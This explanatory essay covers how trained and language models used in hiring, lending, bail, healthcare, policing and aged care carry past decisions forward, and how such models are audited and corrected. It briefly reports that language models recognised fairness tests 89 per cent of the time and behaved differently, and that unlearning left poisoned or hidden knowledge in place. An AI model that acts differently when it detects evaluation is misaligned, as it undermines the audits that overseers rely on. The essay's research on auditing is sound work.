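Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is well known, but the public evidence about it is limited. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon engineers had started building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The software learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the software wouldn't mark down others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case shows that a model can pick up an imbalance between men and women in old files, but it is unclear whether this one was trained to reproduce Amazon's own hiring decisions.

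### Whether such systems freeze the past

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has a broader objection, which would apply even if the old decisions had been fair. In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), she argues that computer code used to apply the law "scales the past" and "freezes the future". She is mainly concerned with legal rules written as code, but she includes systems that act on a trained model's output, such as one that stops benefit payments when a fraud score passes a fixed threshold. Developers can train a model only on past data, so they have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

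That assumption would not hold in a pandemic. If restaurants closed and thousands of waiters fell behind with their rent, the housing office's model would score them as it would score people with the same arrears in an ordinary year. A caseworker who followed the news would know about the closures and could take them into account.

One reply is that written rules and precedent also tie present decisions to past ones. An income limit of £20,000 stays in force until a legislature changes it, however much rents rise, and judges follow earlier rulings they might not have made themselves. This is partly deliberate, so that people can predict how officials will treat them. Caseworkers can be just as slow to change how they decide cases.

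The reply is right about rigid rules like the income limit, but less convincing about the rest of the law. Hildebrandt points out that laws also use open terms such as "reasonable", which courts can apply to circumstances that no one foresaw. Hildebrandt also notes that people can contest an interpretation before an independent judge. Precedents, unlike the labels in the housing office's files, come with reasons, so a judge can find that the reasons for an old ruling don't apply to a new case.

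Precedent can also change much faster than training data. If a tribunal rules that six-year-old arrears must not count against a tenant, caseworkers have to follow the ruling the next day. If the office only added the ruling to its files and retrained the model, the ruling would be one label among 20,001 and would hardly change the model's weights. Somebody would have to notice the ruling and change the model deliberately.

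How much Hildebrandt's objection matters in practice depends on the safeguards around the model. She accepts that people could still challenge its output in court, but expects this to lead to a lot of litigation. An office that retrains its model often and lets caseworkers depart from the score in unusual cases locks in past decisions much less than one that does neither.

### When a general language model decides

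The developer of a general language model first trains a base model to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjusts it in post-training, using examples and ratings to encourage better answers. The housing office's own files play no part unless the office gives the model old decisions to imitate. Without those decisions, the model isn't estimating what this office would have decided. It may carry prejudices from the text, or new tendencies from the developer's attempts to correct those prejudices.

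Most audits of such models send them job applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each. In every pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and the model decided whether to call each applicant back. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found at large American companies.

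All 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, one by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training probably explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general change that year is limited. The results also mean that the housing office could change which applicants it favours by switching to its vendor's newer model, even if the law and its staff stayed the same.

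Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The two studies are compatible, since many of the gaps Gao and colleagues found were under 1 point and took very large samples to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran also couldn't rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

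Vohra and Ravikiran found that a candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as race, or more. Candidates listed first were ranked 0.11 places higher on average in a ranking of four. Testing is also difficult because models often recognise it. When the candidates were identical apart from their names, the models ranked them all equal. Asked in an open question what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of candidates with different qualifications, which the models identified as tests only 2 per cent of the time.

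*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. The question's format affected the results more. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and when the models compared two résumés, the order affected which one they chose. The models' stated reasons also often failed to match their decisions. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in simulated immigration choices, where models wrote that gender should not matter but still slightly favored women, as human participants had.

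Names are a narrow test, however. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than their base versions to choose older workers. In one family of models, the researchers traced this increase in bias to the stage of post-training that uses example answers, which also did most to improve the models' selection of applicants by skill and experience. They also found that different models tend to share biases. An older applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply to another company, but this won't help much if both companies use models with the same bias.

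*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the housing office. It used real records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Two language models compared pairs of households, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking by need, then repeated the whole process. The two rankings from the same model had correlations of between .03 and .48, so a household could move a long way up or down the list for no reason. The rankings had almost no relationship to the city's official scores.

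The main advantage of Goldberg's models was consistency, which these language models lacked. But Pokharel and colleagues had to use two small models from 2024 for the rankings, because the records were confidential and could not leave their own computers. They also tested larger models on ten published pairs of households. Those models usually made the same choice each time they were given the same pair, so inconsistency may be much less of a problem in current systems.

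They also checked how well each ranking predicted which households caseworkers had given intensive help. They measured the chance that a ranking placed a household that got help above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The main official score reached 0.69 for single adults but only 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, and the language models did no better overall. Who got help depended heavily on things the questionnaires didn't record, such as whether suitable housing was free that day. A model trained on those caseworkers' decisions might have struggled to repeat them too.

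## Models trained on outcomes that past decisions shaped

The housing office could change its model's label so that the model predicts which tenants will lose their homes instead of copying caseworkers' decisions. Similarly, a bank can predict repayment instead of its loan officers' approvals, and a court can predict whether a defendant will return for trial. This seems to remove the influence of the institution's past decisions, because a prejudiced loan officer can refuse someone a loan but can't make a good borrower default.

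The change removes some of the influence of past decisions. If enough southern borrowers got loans and repaid them, a loan officer's old dislike of southerners no longer lowers a southern applicant's score. But past decisions still determine whose outcomes the bank sees. They can also affect the outcomes themselves, and once a model is in use, its own decisions affect the data it is next trained on.

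### People whose outcomes nobody saw

A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels: the data contain outcomes only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected. A model trained on the bank's files estimates

P(repaid | recorded facts, received a loan),

but to decide on a new applicant, the bank needs

P(would repay | recorded facts).

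A model trained on past loans estimates how likely applicants are to repay from the records of those who got loans. Its estimates also apply to those who were refused if, among people with the same recorded facts, they would have been as likely to repay. That is doubtful when loan officers meet the applicants and notice things they don't record.

Suppose 200 applicants have identical files. Loan officers interview them and lend to the 100 who seem more reliable, of whom 90 repay. If the bank had also lent to the other 100, 60 of them would have repaid. The true repayment rate is therefore 150 in 200, or 0.75, but a model trained only on the loans the bank made gives all 200 applicants a score of 0.9. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to everyone who scores above 0.8, it will expect one in ten of these borrowers to default, but one in four will.

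If prejudiced loan officers lent to southerners only when they seemed exceptionally promising, the southern borrowers in the files may have repaid more often than the northern ones. A model that uses the district would then score southerners higher. So selective labels can reverse an old prejudice as well as preserve it, and the files alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

The problem is worst for a kind of applicant whom nobody ever selected, because there are no observed outcomes to learn from. Statisticians often study this problem, known as selective labels, but the usual corrections assume that everyone had a real chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when experts select people by predicting the same outcome as the model. It proposes learning from the experts' decisions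 where they are very confident and from observed outcomes elsewhere. This is sensible if the experts are right, but if they all share a mistake, the model will copy their decisions in the cases where nobody has tested them.

The Minneapolis Fed points out that a decision-maker's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision, such as a loan that the borrower doesn't repay. A bank that is too strict therefore collects hardly any evidence that it is rejecting people who would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, particularly where institutions screen people in or out.

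### Learning from lenient judges

Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published a way to work around this missing information, using about 750,000 release decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on records of released defendants to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk New York law told judges to consider.

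The method relies on some judges being more lenient than others. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the model choose the 10 riskiest to jail. This leaves two groups of 80 released defendants. If fewer people in the model's group missed court, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail. The comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done, because everyone in both groups was actually released.

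The model did better than the stricter judges on this test. In a simulation of a citywide policy, following the model cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the share of defendants jailed. The city could instead have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The researchers also found that the model could keep such gains while reducing racial disparities.

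Comparing judges can show only what happens when a lenient judge becomes stricter, not whether the 10 people the lenient judge jailed were safe to release. For the citywide figures, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. Another approach is to estimate the average risk of all defendants by imagining a judge who releases nearly everyone. No such judge exists, so statisticians have to extrapolate from the most lenient real ones.

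*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applied five ways of filling in missing outcomes to models that predict failure to appear. It stresses that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify. It concludes that researchers can compare a model's predictions for jailed defendants with what judges decided, but not with the defendants' actual risk.

Even a randomised trial doesn't remove the difficulty. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for bail hearings, in which judges made some decisions with the score and some without. Where the score and the judges' decisions differed, the score tended to be harsher. But when a judge demanded cash bail, the researchers couldn't observe what the defendant would have done if released without payment on a signed promise to return.

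The New York result also assumes that judges care only about the outcome the model predicts. A judge may worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or may care about racial inequality, and could reasonably depart from a ranking based on court attendance. Kleinberg's team tested for some of these other aims and still estimated large gains. However, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), by two members of the team, reports that algorithms in criminal justice had often been disappointing in practice, and that some were no more accurate than judges.

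New York built a new release tool from the records of more than 1.6 million arrests. According to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, defendants who gave a phone number and an address were more likely to return to court. Under the city's old scoring system, defendants were also asked whether they expected anyone to come to their first hearing. Studying outcomes showed that the answer had no predictive value, which helped the city drop the question.

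### Outcomes that the institution helped to produce

Many outcomes in the data are partly the result of an institution's actions, unlike a missed court date, which is largely the defendant's doing. These outcomes serve as proxies, measured quantities that stand in for ones nobody measured.

Arrest is the standard example. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson explains in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that most tools said to predict crime really predict arrest, because no one has a record of who committed which crimes. In FBI data for 2017, police cleared only 45.6 per cent of violent offences and 17.6 per cent of property offences by arrest. Black Americans had at least twice the arrest rate of white Americans that year in every category except drink-driving, drunkenness and breaches of liquor laws.

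Arrests can be a misleading proxy for offending. Suppose two people each have a 20 per cent chance of committing an offence, but police arrest half of offenders in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's. Their chances of arrest are then 10 and 5 per cent. A perfectly accurate model of arrests will rate the first person as twice as risky as the second, and checking its predictions against later arrests will show them to be correct.

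The best evidence about a proxy in a working system comes from medicine. American health systems use commercial software to find patients who need extra care, and by industry estimates such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores that one widely used program gave patients with the patients' health. The study's records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

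The program automatically picked patients for extra help if their scores were in about the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those picked. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 per cent without the disparity.

The cause was the label, because the program's designers used the predicted cost of a patient's future care as a measure of need. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so a Black patient who cost $5,000 a year was on average sicker than a white patient who cost the same. Cost was a plausible measure because sicker people generally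 do cost more, and an audit of the program's cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

The manufacturer confirmed the disparity in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with health, and HealthExec reports that retraining on such a label reduced the bias by 84 per cent. That is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the disparity. The new label may still understate some patients' needs, because a chronic illness appears in a medical record only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

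The housing office would have a similar problem if it used eviction as the label, because its own payments prevent evictions. Suppose 100 tenants have identical files, and each has a 50 per cent chance of losing the home without help and a 10 per cent chance with it. The office paid 80 of them and refused 20. About 8 of the paid tenants and 10 of the refused ones lost their homes, so the model gives such tenants a risk of 0.18. Another 100 tenants each had a 25 per cent chance of eviction without help, and the office refused them all. The model gives them a risk of 0.25 and ranks them as needier than the first group, although their risk without help is half as high. The office could train the model only on tenants it refused, but that would bring back the problem of selective labels.

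### Patrols that follow the records

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions produce the data it later learns from. Police forces risk creating one when they use software to decide where to patrol, because officers record more crime where they spend more time.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to where Black residents lived at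 about twice the rate it sent them to where white residents lived, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

PredPol's algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already selected.

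This was a simulation, and critics raised some fair objections. People don't always take drugs at home, and PredPol said it didn't predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which research suggests happens mostly indoors. The feedback result depends on the assumed 20 per cent but not on the estimates of drug use. The Markup (2021) noted that the study didn't use predictions that any police force had received.

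*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district, and each ball stands for a recorded incident. Every day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

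Suppose two districts have the same true rate of crime, but for historical reasons the records show 20 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. The first district gets two thirds of the patrols. Since crime is equally common in both, the next recorded incident has a two-thirds chance of coming from the first district. Its expected share of the records after that incident is

(2/3 × 21/31) + (1/3 × 20/31) = 62/93 = 2/3.

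The expected share is still two thirds, and by the same reasoning it stays there after every later incident. If patrols follow the records, the police will not learn, on average, that the districts are equal. If the police split their time evenly instead, 3,000 new incidents would bring the first district's share down to about 1,520 out of 3,030, or just over half.

In any single city, the first district's final share of patrols would be somewhere around two thirds, depending on luck in the early days. Ensign and colleagues show that this share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 10, which is roughly bell-shaped. Under that distribution, the first district would end up with more than half the patrols about 97 times in 100. Chance therefore rarely corrects the original imbalance, but in this version the imbalance does not grow on average either.

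The imbalance in records grows when the true crime rates differ, even slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other. A fair division would send the second district about 52 per cent of patrols. But if it already has 60 per cent of the records, and so gets 60 per cent of the patrols, the chance that the next recorded incident comes from there is 0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10), or about 62 per cent. This chance is always slightly higher than the district's existing share of the records, so its share gradually rises until it receives all the patrols. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas this way, the busier one eventually received all the patrols, although its estimated share of the crime was 56.7 per cent.

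Crime reports from residents reduce the error, because they don't depend on where the police are, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol the place. With patrols split two to one, the police would keep a third of the incidents they found in the first district and two thirds in the second. For every patrol that finds a crime, each district then adds an average of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of a record, and the shares drift towards one half. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought the patrols close to the right division, though the results were still noisy.

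The correction works only if officers find crimes at the true rate and residents report them at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area. The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter offenders, recorded crime in a heavily policed district might fall, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### Whether any prediction repeats the past

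Mayson thinks these technical problems distract from a deeper one. Like Hildebrandt, she points out that prediction projects the past into the future. If an event happened more often to Black people in the past, an accurate algorithm will predict that it will happen more often to them in future. Judges and police officers also predict from the past, only less precisely. Replacing an algorithm with a judge's intuition would therefore hide the inequality without reducing it.

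A field experiment in Los Angeles is consistent with that last point. Some patrols followed an algorithm's predictions and others followed those of human crime analysts, and the racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two groups. This doesn't show that either set of patrols was fair, since the analysts also worked from police records.

Mayson distinguishes two reasons why arrest rates might differ between racial groups. Police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, as they have with marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at about the same rate. Or the groups may commit a particular offence at different rates because of social and economic circumstances. In the first case, the remedy is to use a better label or, if none is available, to make no prediction. In the second, no change to the data will remove the disparity without making the prediction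 less accurate, so she suggests changing how authorities respond to risk. For example, a court could offer a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing a lift to the courthouse instead of jailing them.

Mayson's general claim holds whatever the model predicts, but the health study shows that the effects depend heavily on which outcome is chosen. Black patients were sicker, and hospitals spent less on them than on other patients who were equally sick. Predicting cost carried the unequal spending forward and directed help away from Black patients. Predicting health would also have carried an inequality forward, but it would have given them more help. This strengthens the case for her proposal to use predictions to provide support, and it also means that carrying a past inequality into predictions isn't always unjust.

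Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They see discrimination law mainly as a problem of working out where a disparity came from. A loan officer who refuses more Black applicants may not know why, and may lie about it. With a model, an investigator can examine the choices people made when they built it: the outcome to predict, the facts to consider and the cases to train on. The investigator can then change one of these choices, retrain the model and see how far the disparity shrinks, which is an experiment nobody can run on a loan officer.

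"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" doesn't treat algorithms as objective, and it warns that past discrimination can bias the data. Mullainathan co-wrote both that paper and the health study, which is probably the best example of this bias. The researchers could trace the disparity to a single decision about the label, and the manufacturer could test the explanation on its own data.

The researchers in that study, however, had access that outsiders rarely get. Obermeyer and colleagues say that without a program's training data, objective and method, investigators can only guess why a disparity arises. The Markup found few independent reviews of predictive policing software, because the companies hadn't released their raw data. Access also isn't enough if the people who have it don't look, as with the staff of St George's. And where outcomes are missing, as they are for jailed defendants,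 an investigator can measure how differently a model treats two groups but may not be able to tell whether the difference reflects a real difference in risk.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment to compare bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40 per cent in borderline cases, possibly because judges expect less blame if something goes wrong after they follow a recommendation. This supports the claim that algorithms make some influences on decisions easier to measure. Because recommendations change who goes free, they also change whose outcomes will be available to train the next model.

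### When a score mainly reflects the institution

One way to judge how much of a score comes from institutional history is to imagine that the institution behaves differently while the people it scores behave the same. If Oakland's police had moved half their drug patrols to the richer hills, the recorded incidents and the predictions would have moved too, without any change in drug use, so it is fair to say that the model mainly reflects police behaviour.

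The health score reflects both how sick patients were and how readily hospitals treated them. If hospitals had started treating Black patients as readily as white ones, Black patients' costs and scores would have risen even though nobody was sicker. But a person with severe diabetes would have scored higher than a healthy person either way. The description "mainly institutional history" therefore fits the gap in scores between Black and white patients with the same illnesses much better than it fits the score as a whole.

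The concern that past decisions shaped the outcomes applies least to predictions of missed court dates, at least for defendants like those whom judges have often released. If judges became more lenient, these defendants would behave much as before, though a court that sent more reminders could change their attendance. For defendants whom judges almost always jail, there is little evidence of whether they would attend, because so few have been released, and the model has to extrapolate from other defendants to score them.

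The housing office can find out which description fits its own model by collecting some data that its earlier decisions didn't shape. Among tenants with borderline claims, it could choose by lottery whom to pay and record what happens to all of them, including those it refused. That would show how much the payments help and whether the old scores identified the right tenants. It would also mean refusing some people by chance, so the office would have to justify the lottery to the tenants who lost.

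## Correcting a model after a wrong decision

If a lottery showed that the housing office's scores had been sending help to the wrong tenants, someone would have to correct the model. A correction is a change to a decision, a model or a procedure that removes an error, whether or not anyone takes the blame. Changing software is often quick, but finding out what to change and getting permission can take much longer.

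A manager who tells a caseworker to stop counting repaid debts against tenants can usually expect her to treat a nearly repaid debt sensibly too, though she may forget the instruction or disagree and ignore it. Correcting a whole office means rewriting the manual and retraining thirty people, some of whom will teach the old habit to new staff. A trained model applies a correction to every file from the day engineers install it. But someone first has to turn the instruction into a change to the data, weights or code, and the model will still count nearly repaid debts against tenants unless that change covers them. An AI agent is more like the caseworker because the office can correct it with a one-sentence instruction, though it may not follow the instruction every time.

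### From one appeal to a corrected model

Suppose the office refuses a tenant whose file shows £4,000 of arrears, and she wins her appeal because she repaid the money years ago. The tribunal orders the office to pay her. The next tenant with the same record will still get the same low score unless someone at the office writes down why she won and tells someone who can change the model.

The housing office can't rely on appeals to reveal errors. Most people never appeal, and those who do are probably more persistent or better advised than the rest. Some people don't know that a model was involved. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies authorised to automate decisions and found only four that disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The office therefore needs someone to read all the successful appeals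 together and check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

That person then has to work out where the error lies. In the tenant's case there are at least five possibilities:

- **Input:** a clerk forgot to record the repayment. Correcting the file fixes the problem, which affects only her.
- **Label:** past caseworkers wrongly refused people who had repaid their debts, and the model learned to do the same. The office has to correct or drop those labels and retrain.
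- **Feature:** the arrears field holds the largest debt a tenant has ever had, not the current one. The office has to change what the field measures and retrain.
- **Threshold:** the score was reasonable, but the office set the bar for payment too high. It can change one number.
- **Rule:** a written policy refuses anyone who has ever owed more than £3,000, whatever the score. Whoever made the policy has to change it.

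An analyst can begin by rerunning the tenant's file with the arrears set to zero. If the tenant's score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the arrears lowered it. Comparing twenty other files with the tenants' bank statements would help to show whether one clerk made a mistake or the arrears field is wrong for everyone. To investigate further, the analyst needs the training data and the version of the model that produced the score, which the vendor may refuse to hand over.

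The people with the authority to correct an error often lack the information they need to do it. A clerk can correct a file and the director can change the threshold, but changing a rule may need a minister or a legislature. The vendor's engineers can change the weights, but deciding which past refusals were wrong is up to the director, who may not understand what the engineers are asking. If the tribunal's ruling goes only to the office's lawyers, who pay the tenant and close the case, neither the director nor the engineers will hear about it.

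After making the change, the office should have someone other than the engineers test it on tenants with repaid debts and on everyone else. It then has to make sure the new version has replaced the old one wherever staff use it.

Correcting the model changes only future decisions, so the office also has to review past ones. Suppose it reruns the 12,000 applications it decided in the past two years, and 300 tenants it refused now score above the threshold. It should reconsider all 300, though some may already have lost their homes. The office can do this only if it kept the files and knows which version of the model scored them. It has more reason to skip this step than any other, because reopening cases costs money and few of the 300 will have complained.

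### Retraining changes other people's decisions

Retraining usually changes some decisions that had nothing to do with the error. Training often involves chance, for example in the starting weights or the order of the cases, so a tenant's score may fall from 0.51 to 0.49 after retraining to fix an unrelated error, which changes the decision if the cutoff is 0.5. Mahdi Milani Fard and colleagues at Google called this prediction churn in *Launch and Iterate* (2016) and measured it as the share of cases on which the old and new versions give different answers.

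Suppose a review of 10,000 applications shows that the old model decided 90 per cent correctly and the new one decides 91 per cent correctly. Let *F* be the number of wrong decisions that the new model fixes, and *B* the number of right decisions that it spoils. Then *F* − *B* = 100, but the number of decisions that change is *F* + *B*. The new model might fix 100 decisions and spoil none, or fix 500 and spoil 400, which is a churn of 9 per cent. At worst, it could fix all 1,000 old errors and make 900 new ones. Accuracy is the same in each case, so an office that looks only at average accuracy won't notice the tenants who have lost a payment they were entitled to.

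Milani Fard and colleagues reduced churn by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, without reducing accuracy on their test data. The housing office would have to apply the method selectively, because a model that imitates its predecessor everywhere will also keep some of the error. Changing the threshold avoids the problem. If the office lowers it, the only change is that some refusals become payments.

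### Removing one caseworker's influence

If an office dismisses a caseworker for refusing tenants because of their nationality, her decisions remain in its model's training data. Deleting them from the database does not change the model, because training has already used them to set the weights.

The reliable remedy is to train a new model without her files. The housing office could probably do this in an afternoon, but the developer of a large language model might need months and a lot of money. Machine unlearning is the search for a faster and cheaper way to get the model that training without the unwanted data would have produced.

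"Machine Unlearning" (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a way to remove a file's influence from a model without retraining on all the data. The method divides the training data into parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To remove a file, the office retrains only the model that used it. With 20 parts of 1,000 files each, deleting a single tenant's record takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But a caseworker's 500 files would probably be scattered across all 20 parts, so the office would have to retrain every model. If it expected to need to remove a caseworker's files, it could avoid this by grouping files by caseworker from the start.

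Other methods adjust the existing model's weights to approximate the effect of retraining, but they have done poorly in recent tests. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues planted corrupted examples in training data and found that none of the unlearning methods they tried reliably removed the effects, even with plenty of computing time. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 on language models that had gone through unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent after a common form of compression, which stores the weights less precisely, so the unlearning seems to have hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it.

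Even perfect unlearning would remove only what the model learned from the caseworker's files. If her colleagues shared her prejudice, a model trained on the other 19,500 files would still learn it.

### One model in forty offices

If the vendor has supplied the same model to forty housing offices, its error affects tenants in all of them. In hiring, a shared model also makes it much less useful for a wrongly rejected applicant to apply elsewhere. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in ten good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model in the same way on the same résumé, all five reject one in ten.

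Buying models from different vendors may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, much more often than by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

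A shared model also makes it possible to correct forty offices at once, which a memo to their caseworkers could not do. But the office that discovers the error usually can't correct the model itself. It has to persuade the vendor, which may have thirty-nine satisfied customers it doesn't want to alarm. Those customers also have to install the new version, which will change the decisions for some of their own tenants.

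### Mullainathan's argument

Sendhil Mullainathan, the economist who worked on both the New York bail study and the study of racial bias in American health software, drew an optimistic conclusion from such work in a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. The essay compares two of his own studies.

Sendhil Mullainathan worked on two studies of racial bias, one of hiring managers and one of a health-care algorithm. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically white names got about 50 per cent more calls than similar ones with typically Black names. The work took months of covert effort, and it couldn't establish why any particular manager had passed over an applicant. It also didn't suggest an obvious remedy, since training people to recognise their biases seems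 to have a modest effect at best. In the health-care study, the researchers could find the bias with records and statistics, and changing what the algorithm was trained to predict removed most of it.

Mullainathan is right that algorithms are technically easier to fix than people. A manager can't retrain a caseworker overnight and then test her on 10,000 old files. But people who can fix software won't necessarily want to. Staff at St George's could have edited their admissions program at any time, but left it alone. Mullainathan himself thinks that algorithms need regulation if people are to benefit from this advantage.

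The health software was also a favourable case for correction, because fixing it cost the people in charge relatively little. A better label changed which patients got extra help without increasing the number of places. By contrast, if an agency's software gives people too little money, correcting it increases the agency's spending.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much government-funded care older people get at home. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based. Editing it should therefore be easier than editing most models, because it needs no retraining. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another determines how urgent the case is.

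Australia's aged care funding has eight levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a mistake of one level changes the funding by roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The algorithm combines 11 established questionnaires, each with its own error rate. Its designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers called for. The article reports finding no public evidence that anyone had checked whether people did well on the support they received.

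A human official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. But the delegate must classify people by the method the rules prescribe, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). In The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a department official tells senators that delegates may not override the algorithm and that their role is to check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. Early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the tool became compulsory in November 2025.

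On appeal, a reviewer in the department or at the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again, according to *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt*, an opinion piece in The New Daily by the independent MP Kate Chaney. (Robodebt was an earlier Australian scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients.) A second assessment can correct a wrong answer on the form, but it will produce the same result if the fault is in the rule that converts the answers into an amount of money.

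Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests for review since the tool became compulsory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, about 59 per cent of those 224. A further 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. The figures show that many of the complaints had substance, but not how often the tool is wrong, because people who think their result is too low are much more likely to ask for a review.

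The department and its critics disagreed about what caused the wrong results. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes the department as attributing them to the assessors, which would make them input errors. Many assessors and geriatricians blamed the algorithm. In June 2026 the government made two changes, one for each explanation. One was a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose cases the tool had repeatedly failed to classify as urgent. The pathway helped everyone with that disease without requiring an appeal, but it did nothing for people declining just as fast from other conditions.

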